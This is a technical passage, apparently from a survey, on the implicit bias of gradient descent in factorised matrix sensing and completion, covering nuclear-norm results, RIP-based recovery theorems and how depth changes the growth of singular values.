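With u = e^(2s), the loss is zero when 2u² + u = 20,000, so u ≈ 99.75. The flow ends near diag(0.995, 0.010), with trace 1.005. The smallest possible trace is 1, at diag(1, 0). Direct training from zero instead ends at the solution with the smallest Frobenius norm, diag(0.8, 0.4), which has trace 1.2 and rank 2.

Both methods push the first entry twice as hard as the second. In direct training these pushes add up, so the entries end in the ratio 2:1. In factorised training they multiply, so the first entry grows by a factor of almost 10,000 while the second grows by a factor of 100, and the first accounts for nearly all of the fit to the measurement.

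The example also satisfies the optimality conditions in the limit. Here s ≈ 2.301 and β ≈ 4.605, so ν ≈ 0.4997 and N has eigenvalues 0.9995 and 0.4997. In the limit these become 1 and ½. This matches the proof, which requires an eigenvalue of 1 in the direction where the solution stays nonzero and less than 1 in the other.

A formula by Wu and Rebeschini (2021), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Sensing via Mirror Descent*, covers every starting scale. For commuting measurements and a start at αI, gradient flow on UUᵀ ends at the solution that minimises

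Σ_k λ_k ln λ_k + (ln(1/α) − 1) Σ_k λ_k.

The second sum is the nuclear norm, and its coefficient grows as α shrinks. For large α the coefficient is negative, so the flow is biased toward a large nuclear norm. In the example, the formula gives w₂₂² = αw₁₁, which together with the measurement determines the endpoint.

| Start α | Final W | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | diag(0.99995, 0.0001) | 1.00005 |
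| 10⁻⁴ | diag(0.995, 0.010) | 1.005 |
| 1 | diag(0.610, 0.781) | 1.390 |
| 10⁴ | diag(0.0004, 1.9992) | 1.9996 |

The largest trace that fits the measurements is 2, and training from a very large initialisation ends close to the solution with that trace. The entries have to shrink, and the first one shrinks faster. Factorised training favours a small nuclear norm only when the initialisation is small.

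### Diagonal matrices and sparse vectors

If the starting matrix and all the measurement matrices are diagonal, the matrix problem reduces to one about vectors. Only the diagonal entries x_k = u_k² matter, and the nuclear norm becomes their sum. Gunasekar and colleagues obtain a corollary about solving a system of linear equations Bx = y by gradient flow on the numbers u_k, with x_k = u_k² and all the x_k starting at the same α. If the endpoint of the flow has a limit as α goes to 0 and that limit solves the system, then the limit has the smallest ℓ1 norm (sum of absolute values) among the solutions with no negative entries.

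Minimising the ℓ1 norm is a standard way to find sparse solutions, those with few nonzero entries. In the worked example the equation is 2x₁ + x₂ = 2, and the flow approaches the sparse solution (1, 0). Squares cannot be negative, so this version never finds a solution with negative entries. Writing x_k = u_k² − v_k², with u_k and v_k starting at the same small value, allows negative entries.

For vectors, convergence has a short proof, which Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026), in *Compressive Sensing*, set out in their survey. They measure how far the current x is from a solution z by

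D(z, x) = ½ Σ_k (z_k ln(z_k/x_k) − z_k + x_k),

which is never negative and is zero only at x = z. During training, D falls at a rate proportional to the current loss, and this rate is the same for every solution z. D cannot fall below zero, so the loss has to vanish. Since the distances to all the solutions fall by equal amounts, the flow ends at the solution that was closest at the start. If every x_k starts at a tiny α, the largest term in that initial distance is ½ ln(1/α) Σ z_k, so the closest solution is nearly the one with the smallest sum.

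### Any number of layers

Arora and colleagues proved that, when the measurements commute, the limit also has the smallest nuclear norm at every depth L ≥ 3, again provided that it exists and has zero loss. Here each factor starts at α·I, so the product matrix starts at α^L·I. The result rules out, in this setting, the natural guess that deeper factorisations minimise something closer to rank than the nuclear norm, such as a Schatten-p quasi-norm with a smaller p for each added layer.

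The proof changes in only one place. W again keeps the shared eigenvectors, and each eigenvalue follows

dλ_k/dt = −Lλ_k^(2 − 2/L) g_k,

where g_k is the eigenvalue of the gradient G on v_k. For L ≥ 3 the solution is a negative power where the two-layer case has an exponential:

λ_k = α^L (1 − n_k)^(−L/(L − 2)), with n_k = (L − 2)α^(L − 2)S_k.

The n_k are again the eigenvalues of a weighted sum of the A_i. They stay below 1 because λ_k is positive and finite. As α^L shrinks to zero, λ_k can remain positive only if the bracket shrinks too, so n_k tends to 1. These are the same two optimality conditions as before, and the rest of the proof carries over. Arora and colleagues also confirmed the theorem for two separate factors W₂W₁ that both start at αI.

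Depth affects how quickly the result approaches its limit as the starting value shrinks. In the worked example, a three-layer product that starts at 10⁻⁴·I ends near diag(0.9997, 0.0007), with trace 1.00035, compared with 1.005 for two layers. The unwanted second entry is about the square root of the starting value with two layers, but only about eight times the starting value with three, for very small starts. Chou, Maly and Rauhut's error bounds for diagonal problems follow the same pattern. Their bound on the excess over the smallest ℓ1 norm shrinks like 1/ln(1/α) for two layers but like a power of α for three or more. These bounds are cautious. For this example, they allow an excess of 8 per cent for two layers and 2 per cent for three, while the true figures are 0.5 and 0.035 per cent.

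To rule out the Schatten quasi-norms, Arora and colleagues built a problem in which the limit is easy to find. In its 3 × 3 version the measurements require

w₁₁ = w₂₂ and w₁₁ = w₃₃ + 1.

Both involve only diagonal entries, so they commute. The smallest trace has w₃₃ = 0, and since W stays diagonal during training, the limit is diag(1, 1, 0). Now put a number ε between 0 and 1 in positions (1, 2) and (2, 1). The matrix still fits, its eigenvalues become 1 + ε, 1 − ε and 0, and its nuclear norm is still 2. But for every p below 1,

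(1 + ε)^p + (1 − ε)^p < 2,

because x^p is a concave function. With p = ½ and ε = 0.5 the left side is about 1.93. However small ε is, the Schatten value falls, so the limit of training is not even a local minimum of any Schatten-p quasi-norm with p < 1. Arora and colleagues prove this for matrices of every size from 3 × 3 upwards.

The same example shows that a small nuclear norm does not guarantee a low rank. At ε = 1, the rank-one matrix fits the data and still has nuclear norm 2, yet training ends at a rank-two matrix. For the two-layer form UUᵀ, a more general full-rank start would not change this. When all the measurements are diagonal, exp(S) multiplies w₁₂ and √(w₁₁w₂₂) by the same factor, so their ratio never changes. A full-rank start has a ratio strictly between −1 and 1, and the top-left block could lose rank only if the ratio reached −1 or 1 or a diagonal entry vanished.

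In matrix completion experiments, Arora and colleagues found that deeper factorisations recover low-rank matrices from fewer entries. They therefore did not take the theorem to mean that depth never affects the limit, and they came to doubt that any norm describes the bias in general.

### Why the proof fails without commuting measurements

Requiring measurements to commute is a severe restriction. Chou, Maly and Rauhut note that at most d linearly independent d × d measurement matrices can commute, while recovering a general matrix of rank one takes at least 2d − 1 measurements. In matrix completion, two observed entries give commuting measurements only if they share no row and no column. Even the three known ratings in the 2 × 2 table of films violate this condition, because two of them belong to the same film. A pattern that satisfies it has at most one entry in each row, so it gives no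 information about how the rows are related.

The proof fails at its first step if S does not commute with its derivative, because exp(S)W(0)exp(S) no longer solves the flow. The solution is instead a product of many small exponentials, one for each instant of training, and their order matters because exp(A)exp(B) generally differs from exp(A + B).

Suppose that two measurements observe the first diagonal entry and the neighbouring off-diagonal entry of a symmetric 2 × 2 matrix. Up to scale, their matrices are

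A₁ = [1, 0; 0, 0] and A₂ = [0, 1; 1, 0].

The difference A₁A₂ − A₂A₁ is [0, 1; −1, 0], which generates rotations. If U moves a small distance ε along A₁, then along A₂, then back along each in the same order, it ends up rotated from its starting point by an angle of about ε². The eigenvectors of W can therefore turn in ways that no weighted sum of A₁ and A₂ describes, and the final W need not have the form α exp(2S).

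Gunasekar and colleagues showed that even with only two measurements that do not commute, suitable signals r_i(t) can usually steer W close to any matrix without negative eigenvalues. A proof therefore cannot work for arbitrary signals and has to use the particular errors that training produces. To move W a fixed distance by such loops, the signals would have to go round about 1/ε² times, switching direction constantly, and real errors change much more smoothly. Gunasekar and colleagues therefore expected the rotations to become negligible as the initialisation shrinks, and their numerical tests agreed. Later counterexamples show that this expectation fails in some problems.

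Li, Wang and colleagues explain the difference in terms of mirror descent. If the measurements commute, gradient flow on the factors is exactly continuous mirror descent on the measured quantities. A single convex function, fixed by the starting point and the measurements, then determines the endpoint for any data y. They proved that no such function exists for general losses on UUᵀ, because for some starting point and some loss that changes during training, the flow is not mirror descent of any kind. This rules out a single convex function that covers all completion problems, but because the loss in the proof changes over time, it does not rule out a special description for one fixed problem.

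In simulations with measurements that did not commute, Wu and Rebeschini compared gradient descent on factors with mirror descent, which provably approaches the smallest nuclear norm from a small initialisation. The two methods reached similar solutions when there were enough measurements for nuclear norm minimisation to recover the planted matrix. With fewer measurements, gradient descent tended to reach a lower effective rank but a higher nuclear norm than mirror descent.

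## Random measurements: proofs that the low-rank matrix is recovered

Gradient descent on W = UUᵀ provably recovers a low-rank target from enough random measurements, even when the measurements do not commute. The proofs compare training on the measurements with training on the fully observed matrix and show that the two behave similarly as long as W stays close to low rank.

### The restricted isometry property

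Let the target W* be an n × n matrix of rank r. Write ‖Z‖_F for the Frobenius norm of a matrix and ‖Z‖ for its largest singular value. The measurement matrices A₁, …, A_m satisfy the restricted isometry property (RIP) of rank r with constant δ, where 0 < δ < 1, if

(1 − δ)‖Z‖_F² ≤ (1/m) Σ_i ⟨A_i, Z⟩² ≤ (1 + δ)‖Z‖_F²

for every matrix Z of rank at most r.

RIP of rank 2r ensures that only one matrix of rank r or less fits the data. Two such matrices would differ by a nonzero matrix of rank at most 2r whose measurements are all zero, which contradicts the left inequality. Infinitely many matrices of higher rank can still fit.

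Measurement matrices with independent Gaussian entries, suitably scaled, have this property when m is large enough. For a fixed Z, each ⟨A_i, Z⟩ is normally distributed with variance ‖Z‖_F², and the average of the m squares is close to that variance. With m = 10,000, the typical relative error is about 1.4 per cent. RIP requires this closeness for all low-rank matrices at once, which have on the order of nr degrees of freedom. Stöger and Zhu (2024), in *Non-convex matrix sensing*, prove that on the order of nr/δ² Gaussian measurements are enough, with high probability.

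Completion measurements lack the property if any entry is missing. Let Z have a 1 in a missing position and zeros elsewhere. Z has rank one and Frobenius norm 1, but every measurement of it is zero, so the left inequality would require δ ≥ 1. Recovery theorems for completion therefore need other assumptions, for example about the pattern of known entries.

RIP helps with training because it controls the gradient. With the loss divided by m, the gradient is G = M(W − W*), where

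M(Z) = (1/m) Σ_i ⟨A_i, Z⟩A_i.

If the loss includes every entry, M(Z) is simply Z. Under RIP of rank r + 1, any symmetric Z of rank at most r satisfies

‖M(Z) − Z‖ ≤ δ‖Z‖_F ≤ √r·δ‖Z‖.

The gradient is therefore close to that of the fully observed problem while W is close to low rank. The approximation can fail completely for high-rank matrices, since some of them have M(Z) = 0, so every proof must show that W stays close to low rank throughout training.

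### The first guarantee and its stopping window

Li, Ma and Zhang (2017), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks with Quadratic Activations*, gave the first guarantee of this kind. Their target W* has no negative eigenvalues, and its largest eigenvalue is 1. The factor U is a full n × n matrix that starts at α times any orthogonal matrix. They require RIP of rank 4r with a constant below about 1/(K³√r log² n), where K is the condition number of W*, its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest nonzero one. For fixed K, this takes on the order of nr² Gaussian measurements, up to logarithmic factors.

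They bound the error within a window of training times. Up to constant factors, the squared Frobenius error is at most α√n/K² at every step T with

K ln(n/α)/η ≲ T ≲ 1/(η√(nKα)),

where η is the step size. Take n = 100 and K = 2, and ignore the constants. For α = 10⁻⁶, the window runs from about 37/η to 71/η steps. For α = 10⁻¹⁰, it runs from about 55/η to 7,100/η. A smaller start thus delays recovery slightly and extends the guarantee enormously, so Li and colleagues conclude that early stopping is unnecessary when α is small enough.

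Commuting measurements confine W to a family of matrices that does not depend on the data y, but random measurements do not seem to. For random measurements, Li and colleagues instead show that W stays close to matrices of rank at most r.

The factorised form is still essential, because M spreads small measurement errors over all directions. Direct training adds these errors to W at every step, while factorised training adds little of them wherever U is tiny. Li and colleagues also extended the method to networks with one hidden layer of quadratic units, but the corresponding measurements don't satisfy RIP, so they had to modify the algorithm.

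### Small random starts with any number of columns

Stöger and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Small random initialization is akin to spectral learning*, removed the restriction to square U and orthogonal starts. Their U is n × k for any k ≥ r, and starts at α times a random Gaussian matrix. Write W* = XXᵀ and let σ be the smallest nonzero singular value of X. They use the condition number of this factor, κ = ‖X‖/σ, so K = κ². For k ≥ 2r, the assumptions are

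- RIP of rank 2r + 1 with constant δ ≤ cκ⁻⁴r^(−1/2), for a small absolute constant c;
- ordinary gradient steps of size η ≤ cκ⁻⁴‖X‖⁻²;
- a sufficiently small α.

With high probability, after a number of steps of order (1/ησ²)·ln(C₁‖X‖/α), the product satisfies

‖W − W*‖_F / ‖W*‖ ≤ C₂(α/‖X‖)^(21/16).

C₁ and C₂ depend on n, k, r and κ, but not on α. Reducing α tenfold therefore lowers the error bound by a factor of about 20 and adds only a fixed number of steps. Similar results hold for r ≤ k < 2r, but they guarantee a lower probability of success.

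The measurement requirement does not depend on α. Stöger and Soltanolkotabi point out that the detailed version of Li and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, requires a smaller δ, and so more measurements, as α shrinks. That theorem therefore cannot cover the limit α → 0 with a fixed set of measurements.

The condition on α is very strict. For k = n, the upper bound on α includes the factor (2κ²)^(−6κ²), which is about 2 × 10⁻²² even at κ = 2. If the start is also orthogonal, α only has to be below about σ/(κ²n), because U then contains every direction equally and does not need to align with the target first.

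### The three phases of the proof

The proof splits U into a signal part of rank r and a noise part whose columns are orthogonal to those of X. It has to show that the signal grows to the right size while the noise stays small.

**Spectral alignment.** While U is tiny, W hardly affects the gradient, so

U_t ≈ (I + ηM(W*))^t U₀.

This is the power iteration of the fully observed case with M(W*) in place of W*. RIP ensures that M(W*) has r large eigenvalues, with eigenvectors close to those of W*, and that its other eigenvalues are much smaller. The columns of U therefore turn toward the columns of X. The initialisation must be small enough for the approximation to hold until they have aligned. Extra columns in U shorten this phase because a wider random matrix starts out better aligned with the leading eigenvectors.

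**Saddle avoidance.** The product matrix could still remain near a saddle point where its rank is below r for a long time. To rule this out, the proof tracks the smallest singular value of the signal, which grows by a factor of at least about 1 + ησ²/4 per step until it reaches σ/√10, when this phase ends.

Meanwhile the noise must grow much more slowly. Let θ be the sine of the largest angle between the column spaces of the signal and X, and let E = ‖M(W* − W) − (W* − W)‖ be the measurement error in the gradient. The noise grows by a factor of at most

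1 + η(9θ‖X‖² + 2E),

so θ has to be well below σ²/‖X‖² = κ⁻². The angle itself obeys, up to a term of order η²,

θ_new ≤ (1 − ησ²/4)θ + 100ηE,

which keeps it from settling above about 400E/σ². By the RIP bound, E is of order √r·δ‖X‖², so this level is of order √r·δκ². It is below κ⁻² if δ is below a small multiple of κ⁻⁴r^(−1/2), which is the constant in the theorem.

**Local refinement.** Once the signal is large enough, each step multiplies the part of the error in the column space of X by about 1 − ησ²/200 and adds a contribution from the noise. The error shrinks until the noise dominates it, and a smaller α makes the noise smaller. Each phase takes time proportional to 1/(ησ²), because the weakest direction of the target is always learned slowest.

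The RIP constant δ determines the number of measurements, which is of order nr/δ². With δ = cκ⁻⁴r^(−1/2), this becomes nr²κ⁸, or nr²K⁴. Nuclear norm minimisation needs only order nr, whatever the condition number. For r = 10 and K = 3, ignoring constants, the theorem for gradient descent requires 810 times as many measurements as nuclear norm minimisation.

### What happens after recovery

The theorem bounds the error at a particular step and does not cover the limit of infinite training. In one experiment, Stöger and Soltanolkotabi used a 200 × 200 target of rank 5, 10,000 Gaussian measurements and a U with 180 columns, and trained for 400,000 steps. With α = 10⁻³, the training loss and the recovery error both fell quickly at first and then more slowly, and only the training loss approached zero. With α = 0.5, the training loss reached machine precision but the recovery error barely changed.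 In runs that stopped at a fixed small training loss, a smaller α gave a smaller recovery error.

A simpler version of the slow stage occurs in the fully observed problem, where an eigenvalue σ_i of W whose target is zero follows dσ_i/dt = −2σ_i². Starting at 10⁻⁶, it takes 500,000 units of time to halve. *How Over-Parameterization Slows Down Gradient Descent in Matrix Sensing* (2023) proves a corresponding limit for UUᵀ with surplus columns, where convergence can be no faster than order 1/T² after T steps.

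Two separate factors can avoid this slowdown if they start unbalanced. Suppose that the factors are single numbers w₁ and w₂, that their target product is 0, and that w₁² − w₂² = c > 0. Gradient flow gives ẇ₂ = −w₁²w₂, and w₁² never falls below c, so w₂ decays at least as fast as e^(−ct). The paper proves such an exponential rate for matrix sensing, and the rate depends on the initialisation scale.

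Random disturbances during training can also destroy the low-rank bias. A standard way to escape saddle points is to add random noise whenever the gradient becomes small. Ma, Liang and Fattahi (2025), in *Implicit Regularization of Infinitesimally-perturbed Gradient Descent Toward Low-dimensional Solutions*, applied this method to a 20 × 20 target of rank 3. With three columns in U, training recovered the target, but with four it ended at a solution of higher rank with a large error, because the noise moves U away from the low-rank matrices as well as from the saddle. They prove that arbitrarily small disturbances are enough to escape, with only modestly more steps, and that gradient descent with such disturbances recovers the target in overparameterised matrix sensing. In their simulations, a disturbance of 10⁻¹⁵, about the size of rounding error, was sufficient.

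### Learning one rank at a time

With a fully observed target, W passes close to the best approximations of rank one, two, three and so on. Jin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Incremental Learning of Gradient Descent*, proved the same for random measurements. Here, the best rank-s solution is the matrix with the lowest measured loss among those with rank at most s and no negative eigenvalues. As α → 0, W comes arbitrarily close to each of these solutions in turn, for s up to the smaller of the target's rank and the number of columns of U. Until W gets close to the best rank-s solution, the (s + 1)th singular value of U stays close to zero.

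If U has at most r columns, gradient descent from a small enough initialisation converges to the best solution of rank k, so the incremental behaviour does not depend on surplus parameters. With partial measurements, the best rank-s solution generally differs slightly from the first s components of W*, and Jin and colleagues bound the difference by a multiple of δ.

Their assumptions are much stronger than those for recovery alone. The nonzero eigenvalues of W* must be distinct, and the RIP constant must be below 10⁻¹²κ_*^(−4.5)/r, where κ_* is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest gap between neighbouring ones. Substituting this bound into nr/δ² gives about 10²⁴·nr³κ_*⁹ measurements, so the theorem establishes the order of learning but does not indicate how much data is needed. Their simulations agree with the predicted order.

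### Two separate factors

Rectangular targets require a product W = W₂W₁ of separate factors, whose imbalance W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ can drift when the steps are finite. *Implicit Balancing and Regularization* (Soltanolkotabi, Stöger and Xie, 2023) reports that this imbalance stays tiny and almost constant when the target is fully observed. With random measurements, it rises and then levels off at a value that is still small but orders of magnitude larger.

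Bounding the overall size of the imbalance was not enough for a good result, so they also proved that the imbalance is even smaller in directions unrelated to the target and remains at a suitable angle to the target's directions. If the measurements satisfy RIP of rank 2r + 1 with a constant below about 1/(K³√r), gradient descent from a small random start recovers an n₁ × n₂ target for any inner dimension of at least r. The error is of order α^(3/5) for a fixed target. This requires on the order of (n₁ + n₂)r²K⁶ Gaussian measurements.

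Wind (2023), in *Implicit Regularization Makes Overparameterized Asymmetric Matrix Sensing Robust to Perturbations*, reduced K⁶ to K⁴ and allowed much larger starting weights. By Wind's calculation, the earlier theorem requires starting weights of relative size (10K)^(−68K), which is about 10⁻¹⁷⁷ for K = 2. The starting size Wind allows shrinks only polynomially with the matrix dimensions and K, but the inner dimension must be at least about as large as the longer side of the matrix. The proof treats finite steps, imperfect measurements and noise as disturbances of one gradient flow, so the result also holds when the measurements are noisy or change during training.

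### The quadratic dependence on rank

All these recovery theorems for a fixed set of measurements require a number that grows at least as r². The extra factor of r comes from the √r in the RIP bound on M(Z) − Z. Stöger and Zhu proved that a sharper bound of this type is impossible. For Gaussian measurements, some matrix Z of rank r with ‖Z‖ ≤ 1 almost always has

‖M(Z) − Z‖ ≥ (1/16)√(r²n/m).

A proof that covers every low-rank matrix at once therefore needs m well above r²n. But the worst Z is chosen to match the particular random measurements, and there is no reason to expect gradient descent to produce it.

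To use this, Stöger and Zhu imagine a second training run for each of a large but finite set of directions w. Each imagined run uses the measurement matrices with their component along wwᵀ removed, so it is independent of that component and ordinary probability bounds apply. They then show that the real run stays close to all the imagined ones. This proves recovery from order nrK² Gaussian measurements, which is linear in r.

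This removes the quadratic dependence only under stricter conditions. U must have exactly r columns, so the rank must be known in advance, and training must start from the leading eigenvectors of M(W*), which one can compute from the data. The theorem therefore establishes efficient recovery, but it doesn't show that training favours low-rank solutions when solutions of every rank are available.

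Li and Huang (2026), in *Scaled Gradient Descent for Ill-Conditioned Low-Rank Matrix Recovery with Optimal Sampling Complexity*, extended the linear dependence to rectangular targets. Their method rescales each factor's gradient by the inverse of a matrix built from the other factor. This makes the number of steps independent of K, whereas Stöger and Zhu's bound grows as K². The method assumes the rank is known and starts from a point computed from the data.

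| Result | Start | Inner dimension | Measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | small, orthogonal | n | nr²K⁶ |
| Stöger and Soltanolkotabi | small, random | any ≥ r | nr²K⁴ |
| Soltanolkotabi and colleagues | small, random | any ≥ r | (n₁ + n₂)r²K⁶ |
| Wind | moderately small, random | about max(n₁, n₂) or more | (n₁ + n₂)r²K⁴ |
| Stöger and Zhu | computed from data | r | nrK² |
| Li and Huang | computed from data | r | (n₁ + n₂)rK² |

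The table omits constants and logarithmic factors. Wind also obtained a nearly linear dependence on r from a small random start, but used new Gaussian measurements at every step. For well-conditioned targets, the total number of measurements over all steps is then of order (n₁ + n₂)r, up to logarithmic factors. The proofs listed here still require a number of measurements that scales as r² when the start is small and random, the factors have surplus columns, and the same measurements are used at every step.

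### Why recovery does not separate low norm from low rank

Infinitely many matrices without negative eigenvalues fit the Gaussian measurements, and many of them are far from W*. The data alone therefore do not determine W*, so these theorems establish an implicit bias of gradient descent, although they do not identify which quantity it keeps small.

RIP of rank 2r makes W* the only solution of rank r or less. Recht, Fazel and Parrilo proved that RIP with a small enough constant at a suitable rank also makes W* the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. Minimising rank and minimising the nuclear norm would then both return W*. Li and colleagues could therefore present their theorem as a proof of the nuclear norm conjecture under RIP, while Jin and colleagues interpreted the same behaviour as a search through increasing ranks.

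In the table of film ratings, by contrast, the two criteria lead to different completions. These completions differ by a rank-one matrix for which every measurement is zero, and RIP would rule out such a matrix. A test of whether gradient descent favours low norm or low rank therefore has to use measurements that don't satisfy RIP.

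## Three or more layers: how depth changes the growth of singular values

Matrix completion from few entries provides such a test, because the solution with the smallest nuclear norm generally differs from the one with the lowest rank when few entries are known. Arora and colleagues ran this test with products of two, three and four factors. An exact equation for the singular values partly explains why the deeper products needed fewer entries, but it does not determine the rank of the final matrix.

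### Recovery at depths two, three and four

The targets were random 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10. A rank-5 matrix has 975 degrees of freedom and a rank-10 matrix has 1,900, compared with 10,000 entries. Arora and colleagues revealed a random subset of the entries and varied its size in steps of 250. Every factor was a full 100 × 100 matrix, so the factorisation did not restrict the rank. The factors started with Gaussian entries of standard deviation α = 0.001 (here α is the scale of a single factor), and the step size was also 0.001. Each run ended when its training loss fell below 10⁻⁶ or after a million steps.

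Depths two, three and four all came close to the target when many entries were observed, but with few entries, depths three and four had much smaller errors than depth two. The same pattern appeared when random Gaussian measurements replaced the observed entries. Chou and colleagues' 2026 survey reports a similar result for 20 × 20 matrices of rank 2, which have 76 degrees of freedom. Two layers needed comparatively many Gaussian measurements, while three and four layers succeeded with almost the minimum number.

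Arora and colleagues also computed the completion with the smallest nuclear norm for each problem. When they revealed enough entries, this completion was the target, and factorisations of every depth converged to it. With fewer entries, the factorisations ended with lower effective rank, higher nuclear norm and smaller error than this completion. The effect was stronger at depth three than at depth two, while depths three and four gave indistinguishable results. Arora and colleagues suspect that effective rank was also lower in the runs where Gunasekar and colleagues had seen a gap in nuclear norm.

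Arora and colleagues then checked whether the starting weights were too large. Dividing α by 2 and by 4 had no visible effect at depth three or four, but it strengthened the tendency toward low rank at depth two. Under the nuclear norm conjecture, a smaller start should bring the result closer to the smallest nuclear norm, so the depth-two trend counts against the conjecture, although runs at a few fixed values of α cannot refute a statement about the limit α → 0. They add that two layers might eventually match three, but only from starting weights far smaller than those practitioners use.

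The comparison between depths is weakened because the same α gives a different initial product at each depth. With 100 × 100 factors, the entries of this product have a standard deviation of about 10⁻⁵ for two layers, 10⁻⁷ for three and 10⁻⁹ for four. Even with α divided by 4, the initial two-layer product is about six times as large as the three-layer product at the original α. Some of the apparent benefit of depth could come from the smaller initial product.

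Later experiments largely remove this doubt. In *Implicit Bias and Loss of Plasticity in Matrix Completion*, Shin and Yun (2026) compared depths two to five at equal values of α^L, using a 100 × 100 target of rank 5 with 2,000 observed entries. At this size, keeping α^L equal makes the initial product about ten times larger with each added layer, which puts deeper networks at a disadvantage. They still tended to reach a lower effective rank.

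### The equation for one singular value

The equation assumes gradient flow from a balanced start. Write P_l for the product of the factors to the left of W_l, and Q_l for the product of those to its right. The chain rule gives Ẇ_l = −P_lᵀ G Q_lᵀ, and the product rule adds up the effects of all the factors:

Ẇ = Σ_l P_l Ẇ_l Q_l = −Σ_l P_l P_lᵀ G Q_lᵀ Q_l.

Balance turns the matrices around G into powers of W. For example, W_{L−1}W_{L−1}ᵀ = W_LᵀW_L, so

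(W_L W_{L−1})(W_L W_{L−1})ᵀ = W_L(W_LᵀW_L)W_Lᵀ = (W_L W_Lᵀ)².

Repeating this step for all L factors gives WWᵀ = (W_L W_Lᵀ)^L. Hence P_l P_lᵀ = (WWᵀ)^((L−l)/L), and in the same way Q_lᵀQ_l = (WᵀW)^((l−1)/L). The flow of the product matrix is therefore

Ẇ = −Σ_{l=1}^{L} (WWᵀ)^((L−l)/L) G (WᵀW)^((l−1)/L),

which no longer contains the separate factors.

Now write W = Σ_r σ_r u_r v_rᵀ, where u_r and v_r are the left and right singular vectors. Differentiating σ_r = u_rᵀWv_r gives three terms, one for each part that can move. The terms for u_r and v_r vanish, because a vector of fixed length can only move at right angles to itself. This leaves σ̇_r = u_rᵀẆv_r. Since u_r is an eigenvector of WWᵀ with eigenvalue σ_r², and v_r is one of WᵀW with the same eigenvalue, each of the L terms in the sum contributes the same power of σ_r. The exponents 2(L−l)/L and 2(l−1)/L add up to 2 − 2/L, so

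σ̇_r = L · σ_r^(2 − 2/L) · a_r, where a_r = −u_rᵀGv_r.

The number a_r measures how closely the direction u_r v_rᵀ aligns with the direction of steepest descent for the loss. It is positive when increasing σ_r would lower the loss. For a fully observed target with matching singular vectors, a_r is μ_r − σ_r, which gives the growth law from that case. The general equation holds for any analytic loss, including those of matrix completion and sensing. Arora and colleagues use analyticity to follow the singular values and vectors smoothly through time, even when two singular values cross.

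The power of σ_r comes from multiplying by the other L − 1 factors twice. Each factor contributes σ_r^(1/L) to the product, so the other L − 1 factors together contribute σ_r^(1 − 1/L). This term appears once in the gradient for a given factor, and again when a change in that factor is multiplied by the others to give the change in the product.

With one layer the power is zero, so a singular value's size does not affect its speed. As layers are added, speed depends more strongly on size. If two singular values, 1 and 0.001, have the same a_r, the larger one moves 1,000 times as fast with two layers, 10,000 times as fast with three and about 32,000 times as fast with four. *Implicit Regularization in Hierarchical Tensor Factorization and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) calls this a "momentum-like effect", though the effect does not involve the optimiser technique called momentum.

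Adding layers mainly increases the time a singular value spends near zero. If a_r stays at 1, a singular value takes 2.3 units of time to rise from 0.001 to 0.1 with two layers, 7.8 with three and 14.2 with four. The rise from 0.1 to 1 takes about 1.1 to 1.2 units at all three depths. For the same a_r, a singular value changes more slowly with three layers than with two when it is below about 0.30, and faster when it is above.

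For two or more layers, the exponent 2 − 2/L is at least 1, so a positive singular value cannot reach zero in finite time, and one that starts at zero stays there. W therefore keeps its initial rank at every finite time. From a full-rank start, training can only make some singular values very small compared with the others, which is why experiments report effective rank.

Arora and colleagues point out that earlier work by Arora, Cohen and Hazan implies that, for three or more layers, the flow of W cannot exactly match direct training on the loss plus any penalty term. Chou and colleagues instead interpret the flow as steepest descent on the loss, among matrices of a fixed rank, under a notion of distance that changes with W. It is still unclear how this geometry produces a preference for particular solutions.

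### How the singular vectors turn

The value of a_r depends on the singular vectors, which usually move during training. Let g_sr = u_sᵀGv_r, so that a_r = −g_rr. For a square W whose singular values start distinct and nonzero, Arora and colleagues' equations for the singular vectors amount to

u_sᵀu̇_r = −(σ_r g_sr + σ_s g_rs) / (σ_r^(2/L) − σ_s^(2/L)),

v_sᵀv̇_r = −(σ_s g_sr + σ_r g_rs) / (σ_r^(2/L) − σ_s^(2/L))

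for every pair r ≠ s. The left sides are the speeds at which u_r turns toward u_s and v_r toward v_s. A rectangular W has an additional term, which can turn the singular vectors on its longer side out of the space that they currently span.

The singular vectors of W turn only because of the off-diagonal numbers g_sr and g_rs. If these are zero for every pair, the singular vectors of W match those of the gradient and stay still, as earlier papers on linear networks had shown. Arora and colleagues proved the converse, that if all the singular vectors are stationary at some moment, they match those of the gradient at that moment.

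The converse follows directly from the two equations. If neither u_r nor v_r turns toward its counterpart, then

σ_r g_sr + σ_s g_rs = 0 and σ_s g_sr + σ_r g_rs = 0.

Multiplying the first equation by σ_r, the second by σ_s, and subtracting gives (σ_r² − σ_s²)g_sr = 0. The singular values differ, so g_sr is zero, and then g_rs is zero too. The formulas can break down at isolated moments when two singular values cross, but the result extends to those moments by continuity.

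The result does not show that the singular vectors ever stop moving. When σ_s is much smaller than σ_r, u_r turns toward u_s at a speed of about σ_r^(1 − 2/L)·|g_sr|, while σ_r grows at a relative rate of L·σ_r^(1 − 2/L)·a_r. Both rates contain the same power of σ_r, so a small start does not make the vectors slow compared with the singular values. A singular vector can turn substantially while its singular value grows severalfold, unless the off-diagonal entries of the gradient are already small.

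Arora and colleagues measured these entries in experiments. They trained on 2,000 entries of a rank-5, 100 × 100 target and on 10,000 MovieLens ratings. In two-layer runs on both problems, the diagonal entries g_rr were much larger on average than the off-diagonal ones while W was still moving. This supports approximate alignment at depth two, but they did not plot the same comparison for depth three.

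They also tracked the ten largest singular values in the same problems at depths one, two and three. With two or three layers, the values stayed near zero at first and then rose rapidly. With three layers, this transition was sharper and the final matrix had a lower effective rank. They further tested the same predictions in a run on 2,000 Gaussian measurements.

### One measurement at four depths

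With a single measurement, we can compare depths exactly if the singular vectors stay fixed. The loss is ½(⟨A, W⟩ − y)², so the gradient is the current error times A. By the alignment result, fixed singular vectors of W must match those of A, so each a_r is the current error times a singular value of A, up to sign. The error changes during training, but it is the same for every r, so it cancels when we divide one growth equation by another.

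Take two singular values that both start at 0.001, and suppose that the gradient pushes σ₂ half as hard as σ₁. Dividing their equations gives

dσ₂ / σ₂^(2 − 2/L) = ½ · dσ₁ / σ₁^(2 − 2/L).

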